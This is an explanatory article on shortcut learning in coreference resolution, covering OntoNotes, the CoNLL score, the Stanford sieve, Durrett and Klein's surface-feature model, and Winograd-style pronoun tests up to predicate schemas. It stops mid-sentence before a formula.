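# Shortcut learning in coreference resolution: why models trained on OntoNotes fail on pronouns that need knowledge

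## Coreference, OntoNotes and the cues that settle most pronouns

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". "Robert" and "he" refer to the same person, and a program that misses this cannot work out who went to school. Machine translation and fact extraction depend on such links. Since at least the 1960s, researchers have also used the task to test whether a system understands language.

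Most English coreference resolution systems (resolvers) have been trained on one corpus, OntoNotes, and tested on other documents from it. Word matches, gender, number and position are enough to resolve most cases there. But some pronouns require knowledge of how people and objects behave, and resolvers that score well on OntoNotes have often failed on those.

This passage illustrates the vocabulary: "The new president of France landed in Berlin on Monday. Reporters asked the president about the budget, and she promised that it would pass." A *mention* is a stretch of text, such as a name, noun phrase or pronoun, that refers to something. The passage has nine, counting "France", which is inside a longer mention. A *cluster* is all the mentions in a document that refer to the same thing. "The new president of France", "the president" and "she" form one cluster, and "the budget" and "it" form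 another. The *antecedent* of a pronoun is the earlier mention that an annotator or resolver links it to. The antecedent of "she" could be "the president" or "The new president of France", since both belong to the right cluster. The *head word* of a mention is its main word, which is "president" in both phrases.

### What OntoNotes contains

OntoNotes is a collection of English, Chinese and Arabic texts that annotators marked with syntax trees, the arguments of verbs, word senses, 18 types of name, and coreference. According to OntoNotes' *Co-reference Guidelines*, the coreference annotation is meant to link all the specific mentions in a text that refer to the same entities and events.

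OntoNotes became the standard benchmark through two competitions at CoNLL, the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning. *CoNLL-2011 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Ramshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes the first, which used about 1.3 million words of English from 2,083 documents. Newswire was the largest part, at about 450,000 words, and the rest was magazines, broadcast news, broadcast conversation and web text. *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2012) describes the second, which added Chinese and Arabic and enlarged the English part to 1.6 million words and 2,384 documents. The English part now covered seven genres, including telephone conversations and a translation of the New Testament. It has 194,480 mentions in 44,221 clusters, a little over four per cluster, and pronouns are 43% of the mentions in its training data.

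The annotation rules decide what counts as coreference, and they differ between corpora. In OntoNotes a verb can join a cluster, so annotators linked "grew" in "sales grew" to "the strong growth" in the next sentence. They did not link "John" to "a linguist" in "John is a linguist", because they treated the second phrase as a property of John. They skipped the "it" of "it is raining" and the "you" that means people in general. A general noun such as "parents" may link to a following "they" but never to the next general "parents", so one paragraph about parents can yield three clusters.

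The organisers wanted phenomena that people could mark consistently, and the annotators were fairly consistent. Two annotators working separately on the English texts scored between 78 and 89 out of 100 for agreement, depending on genre. In a sample of 15,000 disagreements, a quarter came from real ambiguities in the text, often involving a pronoun such as "this" or "that" with no clear antecedent.

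OntoNotes has no clusters of size one, and this omission matters a good deal for pronouns. Anything a document mentions only once has no coreference mark, so the labels would not distinguish "Berlin", "Monday" and "Reporters" in the passage above from text that refers to nothing. Suppose a document says that Emma thanked Anna because she had helped, and never mentions Emma again. The annotation would link "she" to "Anna" and leave no trace of Emma, the rival candidate who makes the pronoun hard. *SPLICE* (2024) added almost all of these single mentions back to OntoNotes, using a detector that found about 94% of the annotated mentions in the development set.

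### How the CoNLL score works

The standard measure is the CoNLL score, the average of the F1 values of three metrics. F1 combines precision (the share of the resolver's output that is correct) with recall (the share of the correct answer that the resolver found). Suppose a resolver handles the passage about the president correctly, except that it puts "she" in the cluster with "the budget" and "it".

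- MUC counts links. It takes two links to hold three mentions together and one to hold two, so the right answer has three links. The resolver also made three, of which two are right. Precision and recall are both 2/3, and F1 is 0.67.
- B-cubed goes mention by mention and compares the cluster that the resolver chose with the correct one. "She" has a recall of 1/3, since only one member of its true cluster is with it. The average over the five mentions is 0.73 for both precision and recall.
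- CEAF-e pairs each correct cluster with at most one of the resolver's clusters. The overlap of a pair is twice the number of shared mentions divided by the two sizes added together, here 4/5 for each pair, which gives 0.80.

The average is 0.73, which papers usually print as 73.3. Pradhan and colleagues chose an average because each metric has a known weakness. For example, a resolver that puts every mention in a document into one cluster gets perfect MUC recall and loses surprisingly little precision. The organisers consulted other researchers, found no favourite, and weighted the three metrics equally because they had no particular application in mind. They also required exact mention boundaries, so marking "president of France" instead of "the new president of France" gets no credit.

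All three metrics pool every kind of mention. A repeated company name counts as much as a hard pronoun, and repeated names are far more common. The 2012 English test set has 15,232 links. If a resolver got a hundred more hard pronouns wrong, with nothing else changed, its MUC score would fall by about 0.7 points and its B-cubed score by about one point at most. On a separate test made up of those hundred pronouns, the same errors would lower its accuracy from 100% to zero.

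Published results show the same dilution. In *Easy Victories and Uphill Battles in Coreference Resolution*, Durrett and Klein (2013) broke down their resolver's accuracy by type of mention. It was right on 7.9% of the names and noun phrases that had an antecedent but whose head word was new to the document. There were about 900 of these, roughly a tenth of all mentions with an antecedent, and the resolver still outscored the best publicly available systems. Its accuracy on pronouns with an antecedent was 72.0%, but that average combines cases where "she" could refer to only one woman with cases where it could refer to two. Webster, Recasens and colleagues criticize OntoNotes in *Mind the GAP* because simple cases, such as matching strings, greatly outnumber ambiguous pronouns and obscure the results on them.

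### The surface cues

A surface cue is a property that a program can read without understanding the sentence. The main ones are these:

| Cue | Example | What the cue suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "Marie Curie studied in Paris. In 1903 Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize." | Same words, same person |
| Head match | "The new president of France landed. The president waved." | Same head word, same person |
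| Gender | "Tom thanked Anna because she had helped." | "she" is Anna |
| Number | "The minister kept the reporters waiting until they left." | "they" are the reporters |
| Animacy (living or not) | "Anna sold the bicycle after it broke." | "it" is the bicycle |
| Distance | "Emma rang on Monday. Anna rang on Tuesday, and she left a message." | "she" is Anna, the nearer woman |
| Subject position | "Emma rang Anna before she went to bed." | "she" is Emma, the subject |
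| Speaker | One caller says "I sold the car" and the other asks "Did you get a good price?" | "I" and "you" are the same person |

These cues differ in strength. A mismatch in gender or number nearly rules a candidate out. Distance and subject position only make a candidate more or less likely, and in the last sentence about Emma and Anna, the next line of the story could change a reader's mind about the obvious answer. Head match is strong but can mislead, because two mentions of "July" in different paragraphs may refer to different Julys, or the annotators may have left the date unlinked.

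A program can pick up most of these cues without any grammar. Durrett and Klein's resolver looked at the words just before and after a mention, and a verb right after a name is a good sign that the name is a subject. It needed no rule for the gender of pronouns, since the word "she" already indicates someone feminine, singular and usually human. It counted distance in sentences and in mentions, up to ten. The CoNLL organisers also supplied a table of the likely gender and number of nouns and names. For both training and testing, they gave the true name of each sentence's speaker or author where there was one. In both years they wrote that resolvers still relied primarily on surface features such as matching strings and proximity, together with shallow ones such as number and gender.

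### When a cue becomes a shortcut

People use gender and distance too, so a system can reasonably rely on them. The problem arises when it learns these cues and little else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem, defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions.

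Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these pictures perfectly, based on shape (the intended rule), the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. New pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned, because all three still work. A simple three-layer network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the stars and moons elsewhere.

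A test can either draw its examples from the same source as the training data or deliberately change something. OntoNotes is the first kind of test. For most of its sources, the organisers split documents by the last digit of the file number, with 1 to 8 for training, 0 for development and 9 for testing. The test documents therefore come from the same newspapers, programmes and websites as the training documents, with the same habits of naming people and the same easy pronouns. A rule based on gender and distance that works on the training documents will also work on the test documents.

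*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified definition of a shortcut and sets out competing ones. One makes a feature a shortcut if its correlation with the right answer is not causal, another if small adversarial changes to the input break it. A writer uses "she" because the person is a woman, so gender hardly looks like a shortcut under the first definition, while nearness might. For coreference it is more useful to judge the rule than the cue, so a *shortcut* here is a decision rule that scores well on the usual test data but fails when a surface cue is removed or reversed. "Take the woman" works in a sentence with one woman in it, but it becomes a shortcut when there are two and the resolver has nothing else to rely on.

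### Emma, Anna and the Winograd schema

In "Tom thanked Anna because she had helped," gender shows that "she" refers to Anna, so a resolver could find the referent without knowing what thanking is.

If Emma replaces Tom, the sentence becomes "Emma thanked Anna because she had helped." The answer is still Anna, but gender no longer identifies her, since both candidates are women. Both are also singular and human, neither name matches the pronoun, and the speaker doesn't change. Of the two remaining cues, distance favors Anna, the nearer name, and subject position favors Emma. A resolver that always picks the nearest name gets this sentence right, and anyone looking at its output might credit it with understanding.

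The last step changes only the ending: "Emma thanked Anna because she was grateful." Here "she" is Emma. The names are the same, and they and the pronoun are in the same positions as before. Any rule that looks only at names, gender, distance and grammatical position must therefore give the same answer to both sentences. The right answers differ, so the rule gets exactly one of them right, and over a whole set of such pairs it scores 50%, which is chance. To do better, a system needs something that connects thanking with helping and gratitude, because people thank those who have helped them, and the person who gives thanks is the one who feels grateful.

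A pair like this is a *Winograd schema*: two nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes what the pronoun refers to. In the usual example, which Webster and colleagues also give, a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because it was too big. "It" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. A *diagnostic test set* applies the same idea on a larger scale. It is built so that chosen surface cues no longer give the answer, and a resolver's score has to come from something else.

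A system may not need knowledge to resolve these pronouns. The pair about Emma and Anna balances names and positions, but not the words "helped" and "grateful". In ordinary text, "grateful" probably appears more often with the person giving thanks than with the person receiving them, and a system that had learned only this association could pass both sentences. Geirhos and colleagues point to such a case in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of schemas like these. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers re-examined it and found more possible shortcuts than its designers had foreseen.

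## How surface features came to win on OntoNotes, 2011–2013

A Stanford group won the first CoNLL coreference competition in 2011 with a resolver that used hand-written rules and was not trained on the annotated links. Most of the rules relied on surface cues, first matching words or head words and then agreement in gender, number and animacy. In 2013, Durrett and Klein beat it with a model that replaced most of those rules with about 400,000 learned features of the words themselves. Both teams also tried adding knowledge of what words mean, but it barely improved their results.

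### The Stanford rules

The design goes back to 2010, when Raghunathan, Lee and colleagues published *A Multi-Pass Sieve for Coreference Resolution*. The paper uses a news broadcast to show that when a program weighs all its cues together, several weak ones can override a strong one. The reporter mentions "the israelis", then says "we" are checking the facts, and later speaks of "israel". Most resolvers of the time would link "we" to "the israelis", which is nearby and also plural. A safer program first links "the israelis" to "israel", because a people and its country are a very reliable match. The cluster then counts as inanimate, so "we" can no longer join it. The group therefore applied its rules one at a time, from most to least reliable, and let each rule use the clusters that earlier rules had built.

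Lee, Peirsman and colleagues (2011), in *Stanford's Multi-Pass Sieve Coreference Resolution System at the CoNLL-2011 Shared Task*, describe the version that won the competition. It scored 57.8 with only the organisers' data and 58.3 with extra lists of first names, animate nouns and places. The fullest account is by Lee, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Deterministic Coreference Resolution Based on Entity-Centric, Precision-Ranked Rules*, who list ten passes:

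- Pass 1 links "I" and "my" inside a quotation to the speaker.
- Pass 2 links mentions with exactly the same words, and pass 3 does the same after cutting whatever follows the head word, so "Clinton, whose term ends in January" matches "Clinton".
- Pass 4 covers fixed constructions, such as a title next to a name, or AFP for Agence France Presse.
- Passes 5 to 7 link mentions with the same head word under three sets of conditions. "The Florida court" can join "the Florida Supreme Court", but "the wrong runway" can't join "the correct runway".
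- Passes 8 and 9 handle names that share a word.
- Pass 10 resolves the remaining pronouns.

The 2013 account follows a short invented story through these passes. John is a musician who plays a new song while a girl listens, and he tells her, "It is my favorite." Pass 1 links "my" to John, and pass 2 joins the two mentions of his name. Pass 4 links "John" to "a musician" and "It" to "my favorite", although the program deletes such links at the end because OntoNotes does not mark them. Pass 5 joins "a new song" and "the song". Pass 10 then links "He" to John, "her" to the girl and "It" to the song. By then, each cluster has combined its members' information about gender, number and animacy.

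In the pronoun pass, the program searches the earlier mentions from left to right, starting with the pronoun's own clause. This order favors subjects. The program stops at the first mention that is no more than three sentences back and agrees in number, gender, person, animacy and type of name. An unknown property matches anything. The program links "she" to Emma in both "Emma thanked Anna because she had helped" and "Emma thanked Anna because she was grateful", because both candidates are women and the search reaches the subject first. The search order also caused an error in a sentence from the corpus, which says that under the laws of the land the ANC remains illegal and "its" headquarters are in Lusaka. The program chose "the land", which comes before "the ANC" and also agrees with "its".

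Lee and colleagues measured the score after each pass on the development documents, which the organisers had set aside for tuning. Speaker matching alone gave 29.2, and exact match raised that to 45.3. Strict head match brought it to 48.5, the other noun passes to 49.7 and the pronoun pass to 59.3. The exact match, strict head match and pronoun passes alone would give 97% of the full score. Applying all the rules at once instead of in order gave only 53.0.

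The researchers then removed one kind of agreement at a time. The score fell by 2.6 points without number, 1.0 without animacy and only 0.4 without gender, partly because the other checks prevent many of the same mistakes. If removing gender lowers the CoNLL score by less than half a point, the few pronouns that neither gender nor the other features can resolve can hardly affect it. Researchers later tested the system on such pronouns and on text from new domains.

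Lee and colleagues sorted 115 of the remaining errors by cause and attributed 41.7% to missing semantics or discourse. In one error, regulators seized "the thrift" and its owner complained about the seizure of "his property". A reader has to connect the two seizures to see that both phrases refer to the same thing. Another 28.7% were errors in resolving pronouns.

### One choice for each mention

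Durrett and Klein wanted to know how well a learned model could do using only simple properties of the text. Their program first collects all pronouns, nearly all names and all other full noun phrases. Many of these refer to nothing the annotators marked, and the model has to reject them later.

The model then goes through the mentions in order. For mention number *i* it chooses one of the earlier mentions as the antecedent, or the answer "new", meaning that the mention has no antecedent. Each option gets a score, which is the sum of the weights of the features that apply to it, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

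P(mention *i* takes option *a*) = exp(score of *a*) / sum of exp(score) over all the options

This is a log-linear model. In a sentence saying that voters agree when they are given a chance to decide something, the options for "they" are "Voters" and "new". If the weights for "Voters" add up to, say, 2.0 and those for "new" to 0.5, the exponentials are 7.4 and 1.6, so "Voters" gets a probability of 0.82 and the model chooses it. The model chooses separately for each mention, and the chosen links together form the clusters.

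OntoNotes groups mentions into clusters but doesn't mark each mention's antecedent, so a third mention of the voters has two correct antecedents. The training procedure raises the total probability of all the correct antecedents, whichever one the model prefers. OntoNotes also doesn't mark anything mentioned only once, so the procedure treats every unmarked mention as its own cluster, with "new" as the correct answer.

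Most mentions have no antecedent, so a model could do well by answering "new" nearly every time. To counter this, Durrett and Klein raised the scores of wrong answers during training. If a mention had an antecedent, they added 3.0 to the score of "new" and 1.0 to the score of each wrong antecedent. If it had none, they added only 0.1 to the score of each link. The right answer had to outscore the wrong ones even after these additions, so the model learned to avoid missed links most of all.

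### Words in place of rules

The paper's basic feature set, SURFACE, describes both the current mention and the candidate antecedent. For each, it records the head word, the first and last words, the words just before and after, and the length. For the pair, it records exact match, head match, and distance in sentences and in mentions. There are few templates, but each one produces a separate feature for every word that fills it. Words that occur fewer than 20 times in the training data are replaced by their part of speech.

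The features gain most of their power from being combined with mention types. The program stores each feature in up to three versions: alone, with the type of the current mention, and with the types of both the mention and the candidate. The type is "name", "noun phrase" or, for a pronoun, the pronoun itself. In the example about voters, the model has one weight for a candidate headed by "Voters", another for the same head when the mention is "they", and a third for the same head when the mention is "they" and the candidate is a noun phrase. It also has a separate weight for a distance of one mention when the pronoun is "they". The full set has 418,704 features, and the model trains in less than two hours.

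These combinations make a rule for gender unnecessary. The usual method looks up "Obama" in a table of counts, finds 3,603 masculine uses and 14 feminine ones, labels the name masculine and checks that label against "he". Durrett and Klein's model learns a weight for "Obama" with "he" instead. It learns about subject position in the same way, using the words next to each mention. In "Obama met with Cameron. He said ...", "Cameron" comes between "with" and a full stop, a pattern typical of an object, while a verb directly follows both "Obama" and "he".

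In the slides of their talk, Durrett and Klein reported tests of both replacements. They added either the rule or the word features to a smaller model and scored it on the development documents. Adding labels for grammatical position raised the score from 50.9 to 51.9, and adding the neighboring words instead raised it to 53.4. From there, adding labels for gender and number raised it to 57.9, and adding word features instead raised it to 58.2.

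The paper has the reverse experiment. The authors removed one group of word features from the finished set, which scored 60.06, and then put a rule from the Stanford system in its place:

| Word features removed | Score without them | Rule put in their place | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of the mention | 59.14 | Definite or indefinite | 59.53 |
| Identity of the pronouns, in links between two pronouns | 57.12 | Person, number, gender and animacy | 59.45 |
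| Words before and after | 57.71 | Subject, object or other position | 58.65 |

Each rule recovered part of the loss, and none recovered all of it. Adding all three rules to the full set gave 60.14, an insignificant gain. Whatever the rules captured, the words had already supplied. On the same documents the Stanford system scored 57.67, and the best publicly available English resolver, from a group known as IMS, scored 58.13. (The Stanford figure is lower than the 59.3 above, probably because Durrett and Klein used a later, corrected version of the scoring program.)

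A larger final version also used speakers, nesting, a table of antecedents' likely gender and number, and the parts of speech of the words above each mention in the sentence's parse tree. It scored 61.58 on the development documents and 60.13 on the test documents, where IMS scored 58.26 and Stanford 56.65.

Learning of this kind needs a lot of text. Durrett and Klein note that hand-written rules made more sense for earlier corpora, because a model with many features would have overfitted such small datasets. Webster and Nothman (2016), in *Using Mention Accessibility to Improve Coreference Resolution*, also attribute the method's success to the size of OntoNotes.

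A weight for "Obama" with "he" reflects what a few years of news contained, so it helps mainly on test documents from the same sources. The basic model represents a rare name only by its part of speech, so it cannot determine the name's gender. This may be one reason the final version brought the gender table back.

In the two sentences about Emma and Anna, the basic model uses only one word on each side of "she", so its features include "had" or "was" but not "helped" or "grateful". The difference between "had" and "was" can't affect which woman the model picks. Features of the current mention help decide whether "she" has an antecedent at all, but they add the same amount to Emma's score as to Anna's. The names and positions don't change either, so the model ranks the two women in the same order both times and gets at most one sentence right. The final version can compare the grammar around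 the pronoun with the grammar around each name, but only through parts of speech, so it has no feature that connects thanking with gratitude.

### Where the accuracy came from

To see what the basic model could and couldn't do, Durrett and Klein split the mentions in the development documents into nine classes. The columns separate pronouns from names and noun phrases, and divide the latter by whether an earlier mention in the document had the same head word. Each cell gives the share of right decisions and the size of the class:

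| | Name or noun phrase, head word new | Name or noun phrase, head word seen before | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked in OntoNotes | 99.7% of 18,100 | 85.5% of 7,300 | 66.5% of 1,700 |
| First in its cluster | 98.7% of 2,100 | 78.9% of 700 | 48.5% of 300 |
| Has an antecedent | 7.9% of 900 | 75.5% of 3,900 | 72.0% of 4,400 |

The right answer is "new" in the top two rows and a link in the bottom row. The bottom left cell contains cases such as "David Cameron" followed by "the prime minister", where no word repeats and the reader has to know who held the office.

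In 346 of the middle column's 3,900 linked mentions, the earlier use of the head word belonged to a different cluster, and the model got 1.7% of those right. The slides therefore regroup the cases by whether the correct cluster contained a matching head word. Accuracy was 82.7% when it did and 6.2% when it did not.

In the left column, the model was about as accurate as a program that answers "new" for every noun phrase with a new head word. About 20,200 of the 21,100 phrases have no antecedent, so that program would be right about 96% of the time. The model's accuracy also works out to about 96%. It found about 70 of the 900 links, but it wrongly linked about as many phrases that have no antecedent.

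### Why weak evidence loses

The obvious remedy was to add information about what words mean. Durrett and Klein collected several sources that other groups had used: synonyms and broader terms from WordNet (a dictionary that links words by meaning), likely gender and number, name types, and twenty groups of nouns that a program had formed from a large collection of news. One group contained nouns for things that announce, such as "president" and "leader".

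The new features raised the development score from 60.06 to 60.42, and the gain was not significant on every metric. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for noun phrases that had an antecedent but no matching head word. It fell for most other classes, but unmarked pronouns improved by about as much as those noun phrases, although the new features had nothing to do with pronouns. The researchers took this as a sign that roughly half the gain might not come from meaning.

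Then they ran the same comparison with the true mentions supplied, so that the model saw only mentions that belong to an annotated cluster. The score rose from 75.08 to 76.68, more than four times the earlier gain, and accuracy on the cases without a matching head word rose from 28.0% to 37.9%. Both experiments used the same dictionaries and noun groups, and differed in whether the model also saw mentions outside any annotated cluster.

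Suppose a knowledge cue fires on half of the noun phrases with a new head word that refer back to an earlier mention, and on a tenth of those that don't. The cue is fairly informative, because it is five times as common among the phrases that refer back.

| | Refer back | Do not | Cue fires rightly | Cue fires wrongly | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All noun phrases with a new head word | 900 | 20,200 | 450 | 2,020 | 18% |
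| Only those in an annotated cluster | 900 | 2,100 | 450 | 210 | 68% |

In the first row, a link based on the cue would be wrong more than four times out of five, so the model learns to discount it. In the second row, the same cue is right two times out of three and gets a large weight. Head match avoids this problem because a noun phrase is much more likely to refer back if its head word has appeared before. About a third of the roughly 11,900 such noun phrases refer back, compared with 4% of those whose head word is new. Even then, the model needs other features to filter out repeated words such as "July".

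The training penalties make a missed link much worse than a false one, but they help the cue less than one would expect. In the simplest case, with a single candidate and a single cue, the published formula ranks the link above "new" once about 36% of the cases that the cue marks are true links, where an unweighted model would need 50%. A cue that is right 18% of the time would reach 36% only if it fired wrongly on about 4% of the other noun phrases instead of 10%. Several weak cues that agree could together make the link outrank "new", and Durrett and Klein hoped that better cues would.

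Unmarked mentions also make coreference harder by adding candidates to choose from. The slides illustrate this with "the president". If the earlier mentions are "Barack Obama", "the GOP" and "the Capitol", knowing that a president is a person is enough to pick Obama. If they also include "the advisor", "the Chief of Staff" and "somebody", the same knowledge leaves four candidates. The total number of mentions is about five times the number annotated according to the paper's text, but about three times according to its table and the slides.

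Lee and colleagues at Stanford had run into the same effect in 2011. They wrote two extra passes that used WordNet, Wikipedia and Freebase, a public database of facts, to link pairs such as "America Online" and "AOL", or "plane" and "aircraft". These passes helped slightly when the program was given the true mentions. When it had to find the mentions itself, the score dropped from 59.1 to 58.8, and the group left the passes out of its entry. They suspected that the passes were attaching stray mentions to existing clusters. Those rules had no learned weights, so the way Durrett and Klein trained their model can't be the only cause of the effect. Any method that has to pick out a few links among many unrelated phrases will add false links if its rules are too loose.

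The problem persisted after both systems. Webster and Nothman called it "a known problem case for modern systems" when they split mentions into finer types, which gave some cues enough weight to create new links.

### Too little knowledge in the corpus

Durrett and Klein's second explanation is that even thousands of annotated documents contain too little information about meaning for a model to generalize to new text. A model could in principle learn that "carrier" can refer to an "airline" from clusters that contain both words, but each such pair is rare, and the test documents contain other pairs. When they added features for pairs of head words, the gain was insignificant. Rahman and Ng (2011), in *Narrowing the Modeling Gap*, review earlier attempts on an older corpus that had similar results. In two of those studies, removing the word features lowered the score by only 0.8 and 0.7 points.

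The experiments tested a remedy for each explanation. Adding knowledge from WordNet and other outside sources gained only 0.36 points, so a shortage in the corpus does not seem to be the only problem. The flood of unmarked mentions does not seem to be the only problem either, because a model given both the true mentions and the outside knowledge still got 62% of the hard cases wrong. Both explanations therefore seem to be right, and the unmarked mentions probably matter more once the corpus shortage is fixed.

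Pronouns are different because about 4,400 of the 6,400 in the development documents have an antecedent. "New" is therefore no longer the safe answer, and a knowledge cue has to compete with gender, distance and position instead. A year later, Durrett and Klein gave an example in *A Joint Model for Entity Analysis* where outside knowledge helps. Donald Layton took the helm of Freddie Mac, and a "his" follows. A program that relies on the look of the name may take Freddie Mac for a man. Their model chose antecedents, entity types and Wikipedia articles together, and Wikipedia identifies Freddie Mac as a company, which leaves Layton as the antecedent. The model matched the best published resolver on OntoNotes. Knowledge of this sort works much like gender. It rules out candidates of the wrong type, so it can't help when both candidates are people.

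## The first tests of pronouns that need knowledge, 2012–2015

In 2012, two groups of researchers published tests in which every pronoun agrees with two candidates, as "she" does in the sentences about Emma and Anna. Existing resolvers did little better than guessing on the larger test. By 2015, a resolver that used statistics about events got about three quarters of that test right, but its score on OntoNotes did not improve.

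### The Winograd Schema Challenge

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test as an alternative to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it by text mistakes it for a person. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that the Turing test rewards deception and that chat programs rely on jokes and small talk. Each question in their test asks what a pronoun refers to and has two possible answers, one of them right, so a machine can't evade the question and no expert is needed to judge the answer.

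One of their schemas is similar to the pair about Emma and Anna: "Joan made sure to thank Susan for all the help she had given." Replacing "given" with "received" changes the answer from Susan to Joan. The two parties must be of the same sort, so that the pronoun fits both. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so rules based on position score at chance.

A program could still exploit the changed word itself, so the designers also ruled out simple word association. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", in which "carcinogenic" could replace "pregnant", because pills can't be pregnant and a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence. They also rejected a sentence in which a racecar zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text, so they replaced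 the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistic from a large collection of text gives the answer.

People must find the answer obvious in both sentences of a pair. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", "he" is clearly Bill. If "jealous" is changed to "pleased", "he" could be either man, so the pair fails this requirement.

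The designers wrote the sentences themselves because natural text contains patterns that a program can exploit. An ambiguous pronoun, for instance, refers to the subject of the preceding sentence more often than to the object. Writing by hand kept the collection small. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that Davis wrote most of it in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. Many ideas failed because English restricts pronouns in ways that common sense can't override. If a text mentions Barbara's two sons and then says that Ann has no children, a following "Her children" sounds like Ann's, even though she has none.

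The collection eventually reached 150 schemas, and its authors did not plan to supply training data. They ran a contest in 2016, which Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz describe on the challenge's website. Its first round used 60 pronouns from literary texts, and the best of four entrants got 58% right, too few to reach the round with schemas. (Language models passed 90% on the schemas in 2019.)

### A larger and looser test

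In *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*, Rahman and Ng (2012) built a dataset large enough to train a system. Thirty undergraduates wrote pairs of sentences, and a second student checked each pair. Every sentence has two clauses joined by a connective such as "because" or "although", with the candidate antecedents in the first clause and the pronoun in the second. The published version, the *Definite Pronoun Resolution Dataset* (DPR), has 943 pairs, or 1,886 sentences.

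DPR relaxes the rules of the Winograd Schema Challenge in two ways. The sentences in a pair have to match only up to the connective and can differ completely after it, as in "Keith fired Blaine but he did not regret" and "Keith fired Blaine although he is diligent". DPR also allows sentences that can be solved by word association. In "The knife sliced through the flesh because it was sharp", a program can resolve "it" just by finding that people call knives sharp more often than flesh. Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, therefore call DPR an easier variation.

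Rahman and Ng's own system receives a sentence, its pronoun and the two candidates, and learns to rank the right candidate higher. It uses eight groups of features. Seven of them bring in outside knowledge, including two versions of the polarity features below:

| Knowledge | Example | How it finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative chains, typical series of events learned from text | "Ed punished Tim because he tried to escape." | The person who escapes is the one whom others punish, so "he" is Tim |
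| Google result counts | "Lions eat zebras because they are predators." | The program compares the counts for "lions are predators" and "zebras are predators" |
| FrameNet, a database of the roles in events | "John killed Jim, so he was arrested." | The program searches again with "killer" and "victim" in place of the names |
| Polarity, or whether words are positive or negative | "John was defeated by Jim in the election because he is more popular." | Winning and popularity are both positive, so "he" is Jim |
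| Verbs on either side of a connective | "Google bought Motorola because they want its customer base." | "Buy because want" occurs 860 times in a large text collection, so the program picks the subject, Google |
| Nouns and the verbs they go with | "The man stole the neighbor's bike because he needed one." | "Man" is more strongly associated with needing than "neighbor" is |

The eighth group has 68,331 features for words and word combinations in the training sentences.

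On the 564 test sentences, the Stanford resolver got 40.1% of the pronouns right and 29.8% wrong, and left the rest unresolved. If half of the unresolved pronouns count as right, as expected from random guessing, its accuracy is 55.1%. Rahman and Ng's system reached 73.1%.

Some of that success came from the kind of association that Levesque and colleagues had tried to exclude. When Rahman and Ng trained a system on the Google counts alone, it made a decision on 40% of the sentences and was right on 82% of those. With only narrative chains, which connect the events in the two clauses, it made a decision on 55% of the sentences but was right on only 56% of those. Removing the Google counts from the full system lowered its accuracy to 66.0%, and removing the chains lowered it to 69.0%.

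The two sentences about Emma and Anna show why connecting events was harder. Google counts don't help when both candidates are first names. A narrative chain could link being thanked to having helped and find Anna, but chains contain only verbs and would miss "grateful". The rule for connectives covers adjectives, so if "thank because grateful" were frequent enough, the rule would correctly pick the subject, Emma. But it would also pick Emma for "thank because help", where the answer is Anna, so the system would have to learn which source to trust.

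### Predicate schemas

In *Solving Hard Coreference Problems*, Peng, Khashabi and Roth (2015) wanted a single resolver for both hard pronouns and ordinary documents. They represented knowledge as *predicate schemas*. A predicate is a verb or similar phrase, such as "bend" or "be afraid of", and a schema records who or what fills its roles, with a score for how likely that combination is.

The simpler type of schema has one predicate. In "A bird perched on the limb and it bent", resolving "it" requires knowing that limbs bend more often than birds do. The other type has two predicates that share a participant, and the connective between them. In "Jimbo was afraid of Bobbert because he gets scared around new people", it helps to know that a person who is afraid of someone is more likely to get scared than the person they fear.

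Peng and colleagues judged that 16.8% of DPR's sentences need the one-predicate type and 56.2% the two-predicate type. Neither type is enough for the remaining 27.0%, such as "Lakshman asked Vivan to get him some ice cream because he was hot".

The scores came mainly from Gigaword, a collection of about 4.1 million documents with no coreference labels. A program extracted each verb with its subject and object. For a schema with one predicate, the score is the logarithm of the number of times the combination occurs.

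Handling two predicates is harder, because the program has to know that the same person takes part in both events. The program looked at verbs up to three sentences apart and used two rules to match participants. It counted two nouns as the same participant if their head words matched. It also matched a person's name with a later pronoun that agreed in gender and number.

These surface cues also settle most cases in OntoNotes. In "Tom thanked Anna because she had helped", gender shows that "she" is Anna, so the sentence would add one to the count of cases where the object of "thank" is the subject of "help". The program kept only the verbs, the roles and the connective, so the count also applies to "Emma thanked Anna because she had helped", where gender can't resolve the pronoun.

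Three smaller sources added further scores: how often words occur near each other in Wikipedia, Google result counts, and polarity.

### From scores to constraints

Peng and colleagues turned these scores into constraints in an integer linear program, which finds the whole numbers that maximize a sum while satisfying a set of inequalities. They argued that if the scores were instead given to the resolver as features, with weights set by training, strong but rare evidence would lose its influence.

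For every earlier mention *u* and later mention *v*, the resolver has a learned score f(u,v) for linking them. The variable y(u,v) is 1 if it makes the link and 0 if it does not. The program maximizes

sum of f(u,v) × y(u,v) over all pairs

with at most one antecedent for each mention. A schema adds an inequality of this form:

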